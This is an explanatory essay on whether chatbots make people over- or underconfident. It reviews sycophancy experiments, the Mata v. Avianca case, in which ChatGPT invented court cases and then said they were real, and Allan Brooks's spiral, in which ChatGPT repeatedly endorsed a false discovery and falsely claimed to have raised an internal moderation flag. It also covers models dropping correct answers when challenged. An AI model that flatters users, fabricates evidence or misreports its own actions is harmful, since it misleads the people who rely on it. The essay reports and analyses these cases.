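The two groups overestimated by almost the same amount. This comparison does not support the title of the press release *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, which Aalto University issued when the study appeared in *Computers in Human Behavior*. People with ChatGPT had less room to overestimate because the maximum score was 20, and a statistical model that allowed for this limit found more bias with AI in the first study. But that analysis compared them with people from the earlier study, who had worked under different conditions. The second study's own comparison group is better evidence, and it suggests that people brought their ordinary overconfidence about logic questions to the answers they reached with ChatGPT.

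### When AI improves calibration

In one recent experiment, people with AI were better calibrated than people without it. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave difficult biology questions to people with little experience of the subject. Some could use several of the leading models of 2025, and the rest could only search the web. Both groups were badly overconfident, but when they were 100% confident, AI users were right about 45% of the time and the others about 35%. AI users were also more accurate at every level of confidence above 40%.

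The AI users may not have been any better at judging answers. If two people are certain of everything they write, and one is right 45% of the time and the other 35%, the first is better calibrated only because more of their answers are right. The study also had only 57 participants, ten of whom answered all the written and multiple-choice questions, so a few people could have had a large effect on the result.

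The same reasoning helps explain why the studies disagree about whether AI makes people more overconfident. With AI, people's average confidence was about 76% on the film questions, where they got 10% right, and about 80% on the logic questions, where they got 65% right. The tasks and participants were different, so the comparison is rough. But if readers start out about equally confident in any answer that sounds competent, their overconfidence will depend mostly on how often the AI is right about that kind of question. The tenant can't learn this from a single answer about deposits, and would need to know how often the chatbot had been right on other points of tenancy law.

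## Three rounds with a chatbot in a rule-finding game

The AI misled people on the film questions because most of its answers were wrong. A chatbot can also mislead someone using only true statements, if it selects the ones that fit what the person already believes. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) treat sycophancy as a biased choice of examples. They argue that it would make even a perfectly rational user more confident without bringing them closer to the truth, and they tested the idea with a number game from 1960.

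### Wason's number game

In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4 and 6 fitted a simple rule he had in mind. To find the rule, they wrote down more sets of three numbers (triples), and he told them whether each one fitted. He asked them to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident of it.

The rule was any three numbers in increasing order, but most students first guessed something narrower. One 19-year-old tried 8-10-12, 14-16-18, 20-22-24 and 1-3-5, got a yes each time, and announced that the rule was that each number is two more than the last. All four triples were in increasing order, so she would have got the same replies under either rule.

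Only six students got the rule right on their first announcement. They had tried an average of eight triples beforehand, compared with 3.7 for the 22 whose first announcement was wrong, and far more of their triples broke the patterns they had in mind. *Failing to Falsify* (2026), which gives the same game to language models, counts 21 of the 29 students as eventually finding the rule.

In *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, Klayman and Ha (1987) call this habit the positive test strategy, which means testing a rule on cases you expect to fit it. Whether it is a mistake depends on how the guessed rule relates to the true one. Suppose someone guesses "rising by two".

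| True rule | Relation to the guess | Triples that can expose the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Increasing numbers | Broader | Only ones that break the guess, such as 2-4-7 |
| Three even numbers | Overlapping | Ones that fit the guess (1-3-5) or break it (4-6-2) |
| Consecutive even numbers | Narrower | Only ones that fit the guess, such as 1-3-5 |

Wason deliberately used a rule of the first type, where positive tests always get a yes. Outside the laboratory, people rarely know which type of rule they are dealing with. Klayman and Ha show that positive tests are the better choice when what is being predicted is rare and the guess covers about as many cases as the truth. For example, suppose 100 people in 1,000 have a disease, and a doctor's rule picks out 100 people, 60 of whom have it. Examining someone the rule picks out (a positive test) has a 40% chance of exposing an error. Examining one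 of the other 900 has only a 4.4% chance, because 40 of them have the disease.

Wason's students chose their own triples and could have tried 2-4-7 at any time. In Batista and Griffiths' version, the chatbot supplies the triples.

### Examples drawn from the user's own guess

Batista and Griffiths' argument has four steps. Here, *h* is a possible rule, *d* is an example, and *p*(*h* | *d*₀) is the probability a user gives *h* after seeing the first example, *d*₀.

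1. The user sees *d*₀ and gives each possible rule a probability.
2. The user tells the chatbot one rule, *h*\*. The model assumes that people state rules in proportion to how strongly they believe them. Among users who all give a rule 80%, four in five will state that rule.
3. The chatbot replies with a new example, *d*₁. An impartial chatbot would draw it from the world. A sycophantic one draws it from the examples that *h*\* predicts, with probability *p*(*d*₁ | *h*\*).
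4. The user assumes that *d*₁ came from the world, and applies Bayes' rule:

new probability of *h* = *p*(*d*₁ | *h*) × *p*(*h* | *d*₀) ÷ [sum over all rules of *p*(*d*₁ | rule) × *p*(rule | *d*₀)]

With an impartial chatbot, repeated examples favour the rule that best predicts what happens in the world. If the user is considering the true rule, its probability approaches 100% as examples accumulate.

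With a sycophantic chatbot, the average over many users works out differently. To find it, multiply the new probability of *h* after each possible *d*₁ by how often that *d*₁ appears, then add up the results. Because the chatbot draws examples from the users' own guesses, *d*₁ appears with a frequency equal to the sum in square brackets above. The two cancel:

average new probability of *h* = sum over all examples of *p*(*d*₁ | *h*) × *p*(*h* | *d*₀) = *p*(*h* | *d*₀)

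The last step works because the probabilities of all the examples under any one rule add up to 1, so average belief does not change. Users receive examples in the proportions their own beliefs predicted, and such examples give them no information about the world.

Each user, however, keeps seeing examples that fit one particular rule. Over many rounds, the user grows more confident in that rule, although the only real evidence for it is still *d*₀.

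### One more triple

Suppose the game uses only the even numbers from 2 to 100, and there are two possible rules. "All even" allows 50 × 50 × 50 = 125,000 triples, while "even, rising by two" allows 48, from 2-4-6 to 96-98-100. Suppose also that the true rule is "all even", and that under either rule every permitted triple is equally likely.

After seeing 2-4-6, a user is 80% confident in the narrow rule, or odds of 4 to 1. The chatbot then shows 8-10-12, which has a probability of 1 in 48 under the narrow rule and 1 in 125,000 under the broad one, a likelihood ratio of about 2,604. This raises the odds to more than 10,000 to 1, or 99.99% confidence. If the chatbot had shown 8-52-14, which the narrow rule doesn't allow, the user's confidence in that rule would have dropped to zero.

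If the chatbot shows a matching triple to everyone who proposes the narrow rule, the user should still be 80% confident after seeing one. The chatbot would show it whichever rule was true, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Jumping to 99.99% would be correct if the triple had been drawn at random from those that fit the true rule, because only one in 2,604 even triples rises by two.

Of 1,000 such users, 800 state the narrow rule, according to step 2, then see a matching triple and become almost certain of it. The other 200 state the broad rule and see random even triples, which lead nearly all of them to reject the narrow one. Average confidence in the narrow rule is still 80%, but almost everyone is now certain, and 800 are wrong. If the true rule had generated the triples, regardless of which rule users stated, nearly all 1,000 would have seen one like 8-52-14 and correctly settled on the broad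 rule.

This result depends on the assumption in step 2. If all 1,000 users stated the rule they thought most likely, all would see matching triples, and average confidence in the wrong rule would rise from 80% to 99.99%. People asked for a rule probably give their best guess, so a sycophantic chatbot could do more harm than the model predicts when most people's best guess is wrong. When most people's best guess is right, average belief would move towards the truth, but only by luck.

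### The experiment

Batista and Griffiths recruited 557 people online to play a short version of the game with GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. The true rule was that all three numbers must be even. Everyone first saw 2-4-6, guessed the rule, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be correct. They did the same after each of two new triples from the chatbot, for three rounds in all.

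The researchers gave the chatbot different instructions in each of five groups. The table shows how many people stated the right rule in the last round and how much their confidence had changed since the first.

| Group | What the chatbot did | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Showed even triples from a fixed random list | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Disconfirming | Showed even triples that broke the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
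| Agreeable | Praised the person's thinking, with no instructions about triples | 11.8% | – |
| Confirming | Showed even triples that fitted the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Default | Ran the game with no instructions about triples | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

People who used the default chatbot rarely found the rule and became slightly more confident. Those who saw random triples found it five times as often and became much less confident. The differences in success and in confidence change were both far too large to be due to chance.

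Other comparisons were less clear. Batista and Griffiths had predicted that confirming triples would lead to fewer discoveries than disconfirming ones, but the difference (8.4% against 14.1%) could easily be due to chance. They also describe the default and confirming chatbots as statistically equivalent, but for confidence they counted any difference of up to 11.3 points as equivalent, which is more than confidence rose in either group. The study also had no group that rated the same guess three times without a chatbot, so some of the 5.4 points may have come from repetition. The same could have happened to the judges who answered Oskamp's questions four times.

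Most of the overconfidence was probably there from the start. Confidence in the random group fell by 56.8 points, so it must have averaged at least that much when participants had seen only 2-4-6. If the default group began at about the same level, its confidence finished above 60%, though only 5.9% of its members were right. On these figures, the default chatbot added slightly to an already large overconfidence and, more importantly, did nothing to correct it.

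### Why most people still missed the rule

About 70% of the people who saw random triples failed to find the rule, even though they had nearly all the information they needed. If the list resembled random draws from 2 to 100, only about one person in 40 would have seen two new triples that were both in increasing order. Almost everyone else could have ruled out any rule about rising numbers, which left "all even" as the obvious choice. An ideal Bayesian considering these rules would have found it. Many participants seem to have given up their first guess without finding a better one.

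The disconfirming chatbot's triples could lead a sensible player from one wrong rule to another. In Batista and Griffiths' example, someone who guesses "increases by 2" sees 2-8-14, which rules out the guess but still fits "even numbers in increasing order". Between 2 and 100, this rule allows 19,600 triples, so it is about six times as likely as "all even" to produce 2-8-14.

Lower confidence did not always mean better judgment either. In the disconfirming group, confidence fell by an average of 20.6 points overall and 15.8 points among people who failed to find the rule, which implies a drop of roughly 50 points among those who found it. So the people with the right answer seem to have lost the most confidence, perhaps because they had just seen an earlier guess proved wrong.

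People sometimes remain confident after being contradicted. In *What's the Difference?* (2026), a study of people who diagnosed themselves with an AI's help, many participants switched to the AI's diagnosis when it disagreed with theirs, and were about as confident in it as they had been in their own. The AI had given them another answer, whereas a triple like 8-52-14 only shows that a rule is wrong.

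More people also dropped out of the random group, where about 16% never gave a final confidence rating, compared with 2% in the confirming group. Confused people may have been more likely to leave, which would make the discovery rate look too high. But even if a sixth of the group left and none of them would have found the rule, the discovery rate would be about 25%, still four times the default rate.

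### What the default chatbot was doing

Batista and Griffiths conclude that the default chatbot was choosing triples to fit people's guesses. They infer this from how closely its results matched those of the confirming chatbot, not from a count of the triples it showed. A simpler possibility is that the model just continued the pattern, since 8-10-12 is a likely continuation of 2-4-6 whatever the user has guessed. The responses to people who guessed "all even" could distinguish these explanations, because a sycophantic chatbot would show them varied even triples, while one continuing the pattern would still show them 8-10-12.

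The effect on the user is much the same in both cases, because the triple doesn't depend on which rule is true. But the remedies differ, because training a model to be less agreeable would not stop it from picking the most obvious example.

The game also differs from ordinary questioning. Participants stated guesses and received examples, but they could not choose the triples or ask for reasons. The game was abstract, took about five minutes and paid $1.10 whether or not people found the rule. As with the film questions, the researchers had chosen a correct answer that most people would miss. If the rule had been "even, rising by two", the confirming chatbot would have made people more confident in a correct answer.

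The closest everyday case is asking for examples. If the tenant writes "I think it's thirty days, can you give me some cases?", the chatbot may find three real disputes in which thirty days applied. Even if all three are accurate, the tenant would learn little about how many disputes had a different limit.

### One-sided facts in political conversations

Conversations about politics have produced similar results. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 people. Short conversations with a chatbot instructed to agree made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while conversations with one instructed to disagree had the opposite effect. Participants saw the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased.

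*Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) explains that some chatbots in the third experiment gave facts about the topic, while others only validated or disagreed with the participant. One-sided facts accounted for most of the effect on certainty, and validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. This supports the idea that selective evidence raises confidence more than praise does. But attitudes to gun control or abortion can't be marked right or wrong, so the experiments can't show whether people became less accurate.

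The agreeable chatbots in these experiments had also been instructed to agree. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, a later paper by the economists Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), reports that Rathje and colleagues found no effect on political attitudes with uninstructed models. Rathje and colleagues' study therefore gives less support to the 5.4-point rise with the default chatbot in the number game than to the results for instructed chatbots.

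### Users who suspect the chatbot

In their model, Batista and Griffiths assume that users never suspect the chatbot of choosing examples to please them. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, dropped that assumption in a computer simulation. In each round, a simulated user states an opinion and the chatbot replies with one fact, which is weak evidence for one side or the other (a likelihood ratio of 1.5). The user starts undecided, and the simulation counts how often users reach 99% confidence in the false belief within 100 rounds.

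This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, but it happened to half of the unsuspecting users when the chatbot always pleased the user and could invent facts. Restricting the pleasing chatbot to true facts reduced the number, but it was still higher than with the impartial chatbot, because the pleasing chatbot could choose which facts to mention.

Chandra and colleagues then simulated users who knew exactly how a sycophantic chatbot works and had to infer from its replies how often it was being sycophantic. Far fewer of them ended up with the false belief. When a chatbot that could invent facts was sycophantic most of the time, they noticed the sycophancy and discounted its replies. When it was sycophantic in 10% to 50% of its replies, it still misled them more often than an impartial chatbot did. A chatbot limited to true facts was more effective at misleading these users than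 one that could invent them, probably because selecting facts is harder to detect than inventing them.

The users were simulated, and real users may be more or less suspicious. But Chandra and colleagues describe one real case that fits the simulation results. In 2025, after weeks of conversation with a chatbot, an accountant named Eugene Torres came to believe he was trapped in a false universe. He eventually suspected the chatbot of sycophancy, but his delusion continued.

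### When a sycophantic chatbot helps

Conlon and Schwardmann cite Batista and Griffiths's paper, and their own experiment comes closest to a reply to it. They gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as investing money or forecasting a share price. People first said which way they were leaning. Some then discussed the decision with an AI chatbot, and others decided without one.

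The chatbot was sycophantic, raising 63% more arguments for people's initial leanings than against them. Yet people who talked to it moved away from those leanings on average, by a modest 0.22 standard deviations. On tasks with a right answer, they became more accurate (by 0.12 standard deviations) and more confident (by 0.14). When the researchers told the chatbot to be more sycophantic, people moved away from their initial leanings less, but they still did not become more extreme than those who had no chatbot. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had expected the ordinary chatbot to push people further toward their initial leanings.

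The two experiments differ in how much contrary evidence reached the user. In one, the chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, so about 38% of its arguments still opposed that leaning. In the number game, someone who saw only matching triples got no contrary evidence, though a single triple like 8-52-14 would have ruled out the guess. A chatbot that leans towards the user's view can therefore still be useful if it regularly mentions evidence against that view.

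It is unclear whether the extra confidence was justified. Conlon and Schwardmann measured accuracy and confidence on different scales, so similar gains in both, in standard deviations, don't show that people became better calibrated. People's confidence that they had made the best decision also rose by almost as much (0.12) on tasks with no right answer, where nobody could check whether the decisions had improved.

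## Asking a chatbot to confirm its own answer

In the number game, the chatbot supplied the evidence and players could not question it. Outside the laboratory, a doubtful user can ask "Are you sure?" or "What is your source?" Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied 98,007 real conversations with ChatGPT and other chatbots. Users replied to a checkable claim or recommendation about 369,000 times, and in 28.7% of those replies they asked for evidence or confirmation, or disputed the answer.

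The figure is approximate because a language model sorted the replies and one person reviewed only a sample of them. The conversations came from people who had agreed to share them, so they may not be typical. The records include only what people typed to the chatbot, so they don't show whether people looked anything up. People often had no link to open, because the chatbot appealed to research, experts or some other outside authority in 31.9% of its answers but included a web address in only 1.33%.

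### The lawyer and the invented cases

In the lawsuit *Mata v. Avianca*, the lawyer Steven Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether the court cases it had given him were real. His client was suing the airline Avianca over a knee injury, and Avianca argued that he had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international flights. Schwartz wanted precedents showing that an airline's bankruptcy pauses the time limit. Judge P. Kevin Castel described what happened next in his *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023).

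Schwartz first told ChatGPT to "argue that the statute of limitations is tolled by bankruptcy of defendant" ("tolled" means paused). It gave a general answer without citing any cases. When he asked for supporting case law, specific holdings and "more cases", ChatGPT made them up. He asked only for cases on one side, like the tenant who asked for examples of a thirty-day limit. On 1 March 2023, a colleague signed and filed the document Schwartz had written, which quoted decisions that neither of them had read in full.

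Screenshots from Schwartz's phone show that he also asked ChatGPT "Is Varghese a real case" and "Are the other cases you provided fake". ChatGPT replied that *Varghese* "does indeed exist". It added that the cases were available in the legal databases Westlaw and LexisNexis, and in the Federal Reporter, which prints US appeal court decisions. *Varghese* and at least five of the others did not exist.

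Schwartz gave conflicting accounts of when he asked. In an affidavit of 25 May, he presented ChatGPT's replies as assurances that had misled him, which suggested he had asked before submitting the cases to the court. In a declaration of 6 June, he said he had asked only after the judge threatened sanctions in May. By then he suspected that *Varghese* was fake, and the reply confirmed his suspicion. Castel treated the changing story as evidence of bad faith. If the June version is true, the questioning didn't raise Schwartz's confidence.

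Schwartz also had better evidence than anything ChatGPT could tell him. He had searched for *Varghese* without finding it. On 15 March, Avianca's lawyers listed seven decisions they could not locate, and in April the court ordered copies. Schwartz testified that he had thought the missing cases might be unpublished or hard to access: "I just never thought it could be made up." Under Bayes' rule, no evidence can raise a probability that starts at zero, so someone who really believed the cases could not be made up would learn little from a failed search. But Castel did not accept that Schwartz still believed this after the court's orders.

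Seeing the text of the decisions was no better as a check. When the court demanded copies, Schwartz supplied excerpts that ChatGPT had generated. The *Varghese* excerpt named real judges, but it cited several more nonexistent cases, and the claim it described changed from one about a wrongful death to one about an overbooked flight. Looking up its citation in the Federal Reporter would have turned up a different case. Schwartz confirmed two of ChatGPT's other cases in a legal database, which may have made the rest look more credible.

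Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool for research, but he objected mainly that they had stood by the cases after several warnings.

### Fifty reality checks

Over 21 days in May 2025, Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter who lived near Toronto, spent about 300 hours talking to ChatGPT about his mathematical discovery. He asked more than 50 times for a check on whether it was real, and ChatGPT reassured him every time. The *New York Times* analysed the conversation for an investigation that DT Next reprinted as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*.

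Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT began with a question about pi. Eight hours later, ChatGPT called one of his ideas revolutionary, and he asked whether he sounded delusional. It told him he was "not even remotely crazy" and listed people without formal degrees who had changed the world. When he asked for proof, it claimed to have run simulations that broke standard encryption. When the experts he contacted didn't reply, it said this was because his findings were too serious. Near the end, it answered "The work is sound" when he asked whether the whole thing might be a hallucination.

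*YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!* (2026), a study of how chatbots affirm their users, reports that whenever Brooks wanted a reality check, ChatGPT introduced a new storyline that encouraged him to continue. So his doubts led to more material that seemed to support the discovery.

None of these replies was evidence that the discovery was real. ChatGPT confirmed the false discovery every time he asked, and it could not have confirmed a real one more often than that, so a "yes" in this conversation had a likelihood ratio of at most about 1.

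A tiny error in judging how much evidence each reply provides becomes large after 50 replies. Suppose someone gives a claim like Brooks's a 1% chance and treats each "yes" as weak evidence, with the ratio from the tenant's example, 0.95 ÷ 0.85. If the replies were independent, 50 of them would multiply the odds by about 260 and justify 72% confidence. But the replies came from one chatbot in one conversation, and each was based partly on the earlier ones.

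Brooks finally described his work to Gemini, the Google chatbot he used in his job. Gemini put the chance that it was true at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". He confronted ChatGPT with this estimate, and after a long exchange it wrote that the discovery was not real.

To test whether Gemini was simply the better model, the *Times* reporters gave excerpts from the original conversation to Gemini 2.5 Flash and to Claude Opus 4, a model from Anthropic. Each excerpt contained fewer than 20 messages, yet both models continued the conversation much as ChatGPT had, no matter which part they were given. The reporters concluded that Gemini had recognised the delusion because Brooks presented the whole story in his first message.

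Giving Brooks's summary to ChatGPT in a new conversation would be a useful further test. ChatGPT would need to have no access to information from earlier conversations, which it can use through a memory feature that is on by default.

Brooks also looked for support outside the chatbot, but much of what he found depended on it. His best friend encouraged him after seeing ChatGPT's messages, and the simulations came from ChatGPT too. The mathematician Terence Tao, whom the reporters consulted, noticed that the work mixed the technical and informal meanings of terms. Brooks, who had not finished high school, had no way to spot this himself.

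Fortune (2025) reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, later analysed the transcript. He used automated classifiers that OpenAI had developed with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to Futurism, the classifiers labelled more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks as showing "unwavering agreement". This figure is hard to interpret without a comparison, since a chatbot should also agree with a user who is right.

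Adler drew attention to another exchange, from after Brooks's delusion had ended. Brooks tried to report the problem, and ChatGPT said it would escalate the conversation within OpenAI. When he asked for proof, ChatGPT replied that the conversation had automatically triggered a "critical internal system-level moderation flag". Futurism explains that ChatGPT could not start a human review.

Brooks is not a typical user. A psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the conversation saw signs of a manic episode, though Brooks's therapist did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional. But Brooks was sceptical enough to keep asking whether the discovery was real, and for three weeks he mainly asked the chatbot that had told him it was.

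### What "Are you sure?" is worth

The two incidents show that a chatbot can stand by a falsehood, but not how often it stands by wrong answers or right ones. In an early attempt to measure this, the FlipFlop experiment (Laban et al., 2023), researchers challenged models' answers with questions such as "Are you sure?" The models often changed their answers, and their accuracy often fell.

In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) ran a similar test on four models released in 2025. They gave each model 200 mathematics and reasoning questions without access to the web or other tools. They then tested three separate replies to each answer, asking "Are you sure?", stating "You are wrong!", or asking for the model's confidence from 1 to 100.

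They recorded whether each second answer was right, but not whether a model had replaced a wrong answer with a different wrong one. The number of wrong answers a model stood by is therefore unknown, but it can't be larger than the number that stayed wrong. This limit gives a minimum likelihood ratio for standing by an answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, kept 122 of its 131 right answers (93.1%) after "Are you sure?", and 59 of its 69 wrong answers (85.5%) stayed wrong, so its ratio is at least 0.931 ÷ 0.855, or 1.09.

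| Challenge | Model | Right answers kept | Wrong answers corrected | Minimum likelihood ratio of standing by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you sure?" | Gemini 3 Pro | 167 of 169 (99%) | 7 of 31 (23%) | 1.28 |
| "Are you sure?" | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 of 131 (93%) | 10 of 69 (14%) | 1.09 |
| "Are you sure?" | Llama 4 Scout | 67 of 73 (92%) | 12 of 127 (9%) | 1.01 |
| "Are you sure?" | GPT-5.2 | 61 of 133 (46%) | 6 of 67 (9%) | 0.50 |
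| "You are wrong!" | Gemini 3 Pro | 155 of 169 (92%) | 11 of 31 (35%) | 1.42 |
| "You are wrong!" | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 38 of 131 (29%) | 11 of 69 (16%) | 0.35 |
| "You are wrong!" | Llama 4 Scout | 59 of 73 (81%) | 18 of 127 (14%) | 0.94 |
| "You are wrong!" | GPT-5.2 | 103 of 133 (77%) | 11 of 67 (16%) | 0.93 |

Claude's rates after "Are you sure?" are close to the hypothetical 95% and 85% for the tenant's chatbot. At the minimum ratio, a tenant who was 70% confident should become 72% confident if Claude stands by its answer, and 75% confident if Gemini does.

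The true ratios could be higher. If Gemini replaced one wrong answer with a different wrong one for every wrong answer it corrected, it kept 17 of its 31 wrong answers, and its ratio would be 1.8. To match the ratio of 4.75 for the tenant's check of the statute, it would have had to change about 25 of the 31, including 18 to other wrong answers. That seems unlikely for a model that changed only two of its 169 right answers.

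Even when the minimum is below 1, a model's keeping its answer can be evidence that the answer is right. GPT-5.2 changed more than half of its right answers after "Are you sure?", so it may well have swapped many wrong answers for other wrong ones. When it keeps an answer, the user should become slightly more confident if it changed at least 37 of its 67 wrong answers, and less confident if it changed fewer.

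The wording of the challenge affected the models differently. GPT-5.2 gave up 72 right answers when asked if it was sure and 30 when told it was wrong. For Claude, the corresponding figures were 9 and 93. Sycophancy is the most likely explanation for Claude's reversals, but it doesn't explain why GPT-5.2 gave up more right answers under the milder challenge. A user who hasn't seen such figures for a particular model can't know how to interpret a change in its answer.

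### How sure the chatbot claims to be

A user can ask the chatbot for a numerical confidence rating instead of a yes or no. Saadat and Nemzer scored these replies by adding the model's stated confidence when it was right and subtracting it when it was wrong. Gemini scored highest, with 13,795, which they took as a sign of good calibration. But Gemini had 138 more right answers than wrong ones, so it would have scored 13,800 by stating a confidence of 100 every time. The score reflects Gemini's accuracy and doesn't show whether it was less confident when it was wrong.

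The other models' scores are more informative. If they had always replied "100", Claude would have scored 6,200 and GPT-5.2 would have scored 6,600. They actually scored 7,876 and 8,543, which is possible only if their average confidence was lower on wrong answers than on right ones. Average confidence on wrong answers was at most 76% for Claude and 71% for GPT-5.2. So the confidence they stated contained some information about whether an answer was right, even though both models gave up many right answers under pressure.

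Llama 4 Scout scored −1,785. About 64% of its answers were wrong, and a model that replied "33" every time would have scored almost the same, though Saadat and Nemzer attribute the score to overconfidence on wrong answers.

Models also seem to be overconfident in their own answers. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) took multiple-choice questions and presented each of the four options as the answer, once as the model's own reply and once in the user's message. Each time, they asked the model how likely the answer was to be correct. The six models were all open-weight (anyone can download and run them) and much smaller than leading commercial models.

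The models were more confident in an answer when it appeared to be their own. The average difference was 18 percentage points when they gave a percentage and 27 points when they chose from a verbal scale from "very low" to "very high". The difference varied widely between models. On the verbal scale, it was 2.5 points for the larger Llama model and 46 points for the larger Qwen model.

The researchers suggest presenting a model's answer as the user's own before asking how confident the model is, which improved calibration in their tests. But three of the four options were always wrong, so anything that lowered confidence was likely to improve calibration. This result alone doesn't show that the models got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Sycophancy could also raise a model's confidence in an answer the user seems to believe, though in these tests the effect of ownership was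 stronger.

To find the source of the problem, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also compared the six models before and after the training that turns them into chat assistants. The average expected calibration error rose from about 6 points before the training, based on the probabilities the models assigned to the options, to about 22 points after it, in chat format. The training made the models slightly more accurate but increased their confidence far more.

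Calibration can get worse still as a conversation continues. In *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked three small open models factual questions from three question sets, then tried to persuade them to change their answers. The calibration error of the models' stated confidence rose after the pushback in eight of the nine combinations of model and question set. For Llama 3.1 8B on trivia questions, it rose from 22 points to 42.

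They also measured Llama's confidence from the probabilities it gave to its own words. In 23.7% of the conversations where this confidence rose after the pushback, Llama had changed a right answer to a wrong one. A user would have had no sign that the old answer was better.

The models' internal states contained better information about whether an answer was correct than their replies did. The researchers trained a small program to estimate, from each model's internal state, the probability that its answer was correct. The program's calibration error stayed below 10 points, even after pushback. Users of commercial chatbots can't use this method because they have no access to the internal state.

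### When a challenge exposes an error

Across the four models in Saadat and Nemzer's test, asking "Are you sure?" corrected 35 of 294 wrong answers (12%) but also turned 89 of 506 right answers into wrong ones. Saying "You are wrong!" corrected 51 wrong answers (17%) but turned 151 right answers into wrong ones. With either challenge, a user who always accepted the second answer would have done worse overall.

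Results differed greatly between models, which the averages don't show. When asked "Are you sure?", Gemini changed only two right answers to wrong ones and corrected seven wrong ones. Its original answers were right 84.5% of the time, but the ones it changed had been right at most 22% of the time. The true share could be lower because Gemini may also have replaced some wrong answers with other wrong ones. The 22% figure is based on very few changes, so one or two more in either direction would alter it considerably.

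By contrast, when GPT-5.2 changed its answer after "Are you sure?", the original was more likely to be right than the new one. It abandoned 72 right answers and had only 67 wrong ones. Even if it changed all 67, the original was right in 72 of 139 changes, or 52%. Even if the only wrong answers it changed were the six it corrected, the new answer was right in just six of 78 changes, or 8%. The researchers marked second answers only as correct or incorrect, so some of these changes may have been retractions with no new answer.

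A change of answer is more useful to someone who can check both versions. If a chatbot gives a different solution to an equation when challenged, the user knows to check the solution and can put both versions back into the equation to see which works.

These results come from problems that a model can work through again. A model may catch a slip in a calculation on the second attempt, but it can't recalculate the deposit limit in a tenancy law. For facts like this, asking the question afresh may reveal more than asking the model to confirm its answer, as it did with the model that gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday. But even if the three dates had matched, they could have been the same mistake repeated.

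It is unclear whether newer models give more informative replies, because no study described here put the same challenge to successive versions of one model. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 came out within weeks of each other but responded to "Are you sure?" in opposite ways. OpenAI said one of its aims for GPT-5 was to reduce sycophancy, but the later GPT-5.2 still abandoned more than half of its right answers after a mild question.

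A chatbot that can search the web might do better than any of the models in this test. If it responds to "Are you sure?" by finding the statute and linking to it, its reply depends on more than its first answer.

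## What people check and what they think they have checked

When a chatbot links to a statute, a tenant can check the answer against it, but only by opening the link. People may feel they have checked an answer after asking the same chatbot about it again or glancing at a page of search results. Surveys measure how much people say they check, while browser and chat logs record some of what they do.

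### What people say they check

*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, in December 2024 and January 2025. Of the 187 who used language models, 38% said they always verify the information they receive, 51% said they do so selectively, and 11% said they never do.

These survey answers may overstate how much people check. Participants saw an example of a hallucination during the survey. This apparently made some of them trust ChatGPT less, and could have made them more likely to describe themselves as careful. Some people who said they always verify also admitted to accepting ChatGPT's summaries uncritically.

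Ryser and colleagues use "verify" for checking an answer against either outside sources or one's own knowledge, so a tenant who thinks "thirty days sounds about right" could count as having verified it. One participant reported following their gut when an answer seemed strange, and another verified answers only if they seemed wrong or unclear. A person with either habit would miss a wrong answer that sounds plausible.

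For *Verification Without Distrust*, Pyae (2026) surveyed 153 people from technology-oriented online communities. About 70% were students and two-thirds used chatbots daily. Pyae asked them "What kinds of outputs do you always verify?" and let them tick several answers. The most common were factual content (68%), numbers (52%) and work-related output (48%). Only 8.5% said they rarely verify anything. The question was worded as if everyone always verifies something, which may have encouraged people to tick a box. But 67% also agreed with the more neutral statement that they double-check chatbot information before acting on it.

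Ryser and colleagues cite two other surveys that suggest people check less. In one, by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, 66% of employees relied on AI output without verifying it. In the other, by the consultancy EY, fewer than a third of users said they regularly verify AI content. These results don't necessarily conflict with the others, because someone who checks only important answers could truthfully say both that they verify selectively and that they rely on unverified output.

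### What a browser log shows

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) asked 199 paid participants six multiple-choice questions, such as which country has the most forest per person. Beside each question was an answer from a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The researchers had prepared these answers in advance, and everyone saw three right ones and three wrong ones. Participants could message the chatbot, press a button that opened a Google search, or use any other website or AI tool. A browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

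The researchers report that 87% of participants used at least one fact-checking tool. This figure can include people who checked very little, because it counts anyone who sent the chatbot a single message or opened a single page during the whole experiment. From the published percentages, we can calculate how many people messaged the chatbot and how many opened a page.

| What participants did over the six questions | People | Share |
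|---|---|---|
| Opened other pages, without messaging the chatbot | 93 | 47% |
| Opened other pages and messaged the chatbot | 51 | 26% |
| Messaged the chatbot, without opening other pages | 29 | 15% |
| Neither | 26 | 13% |

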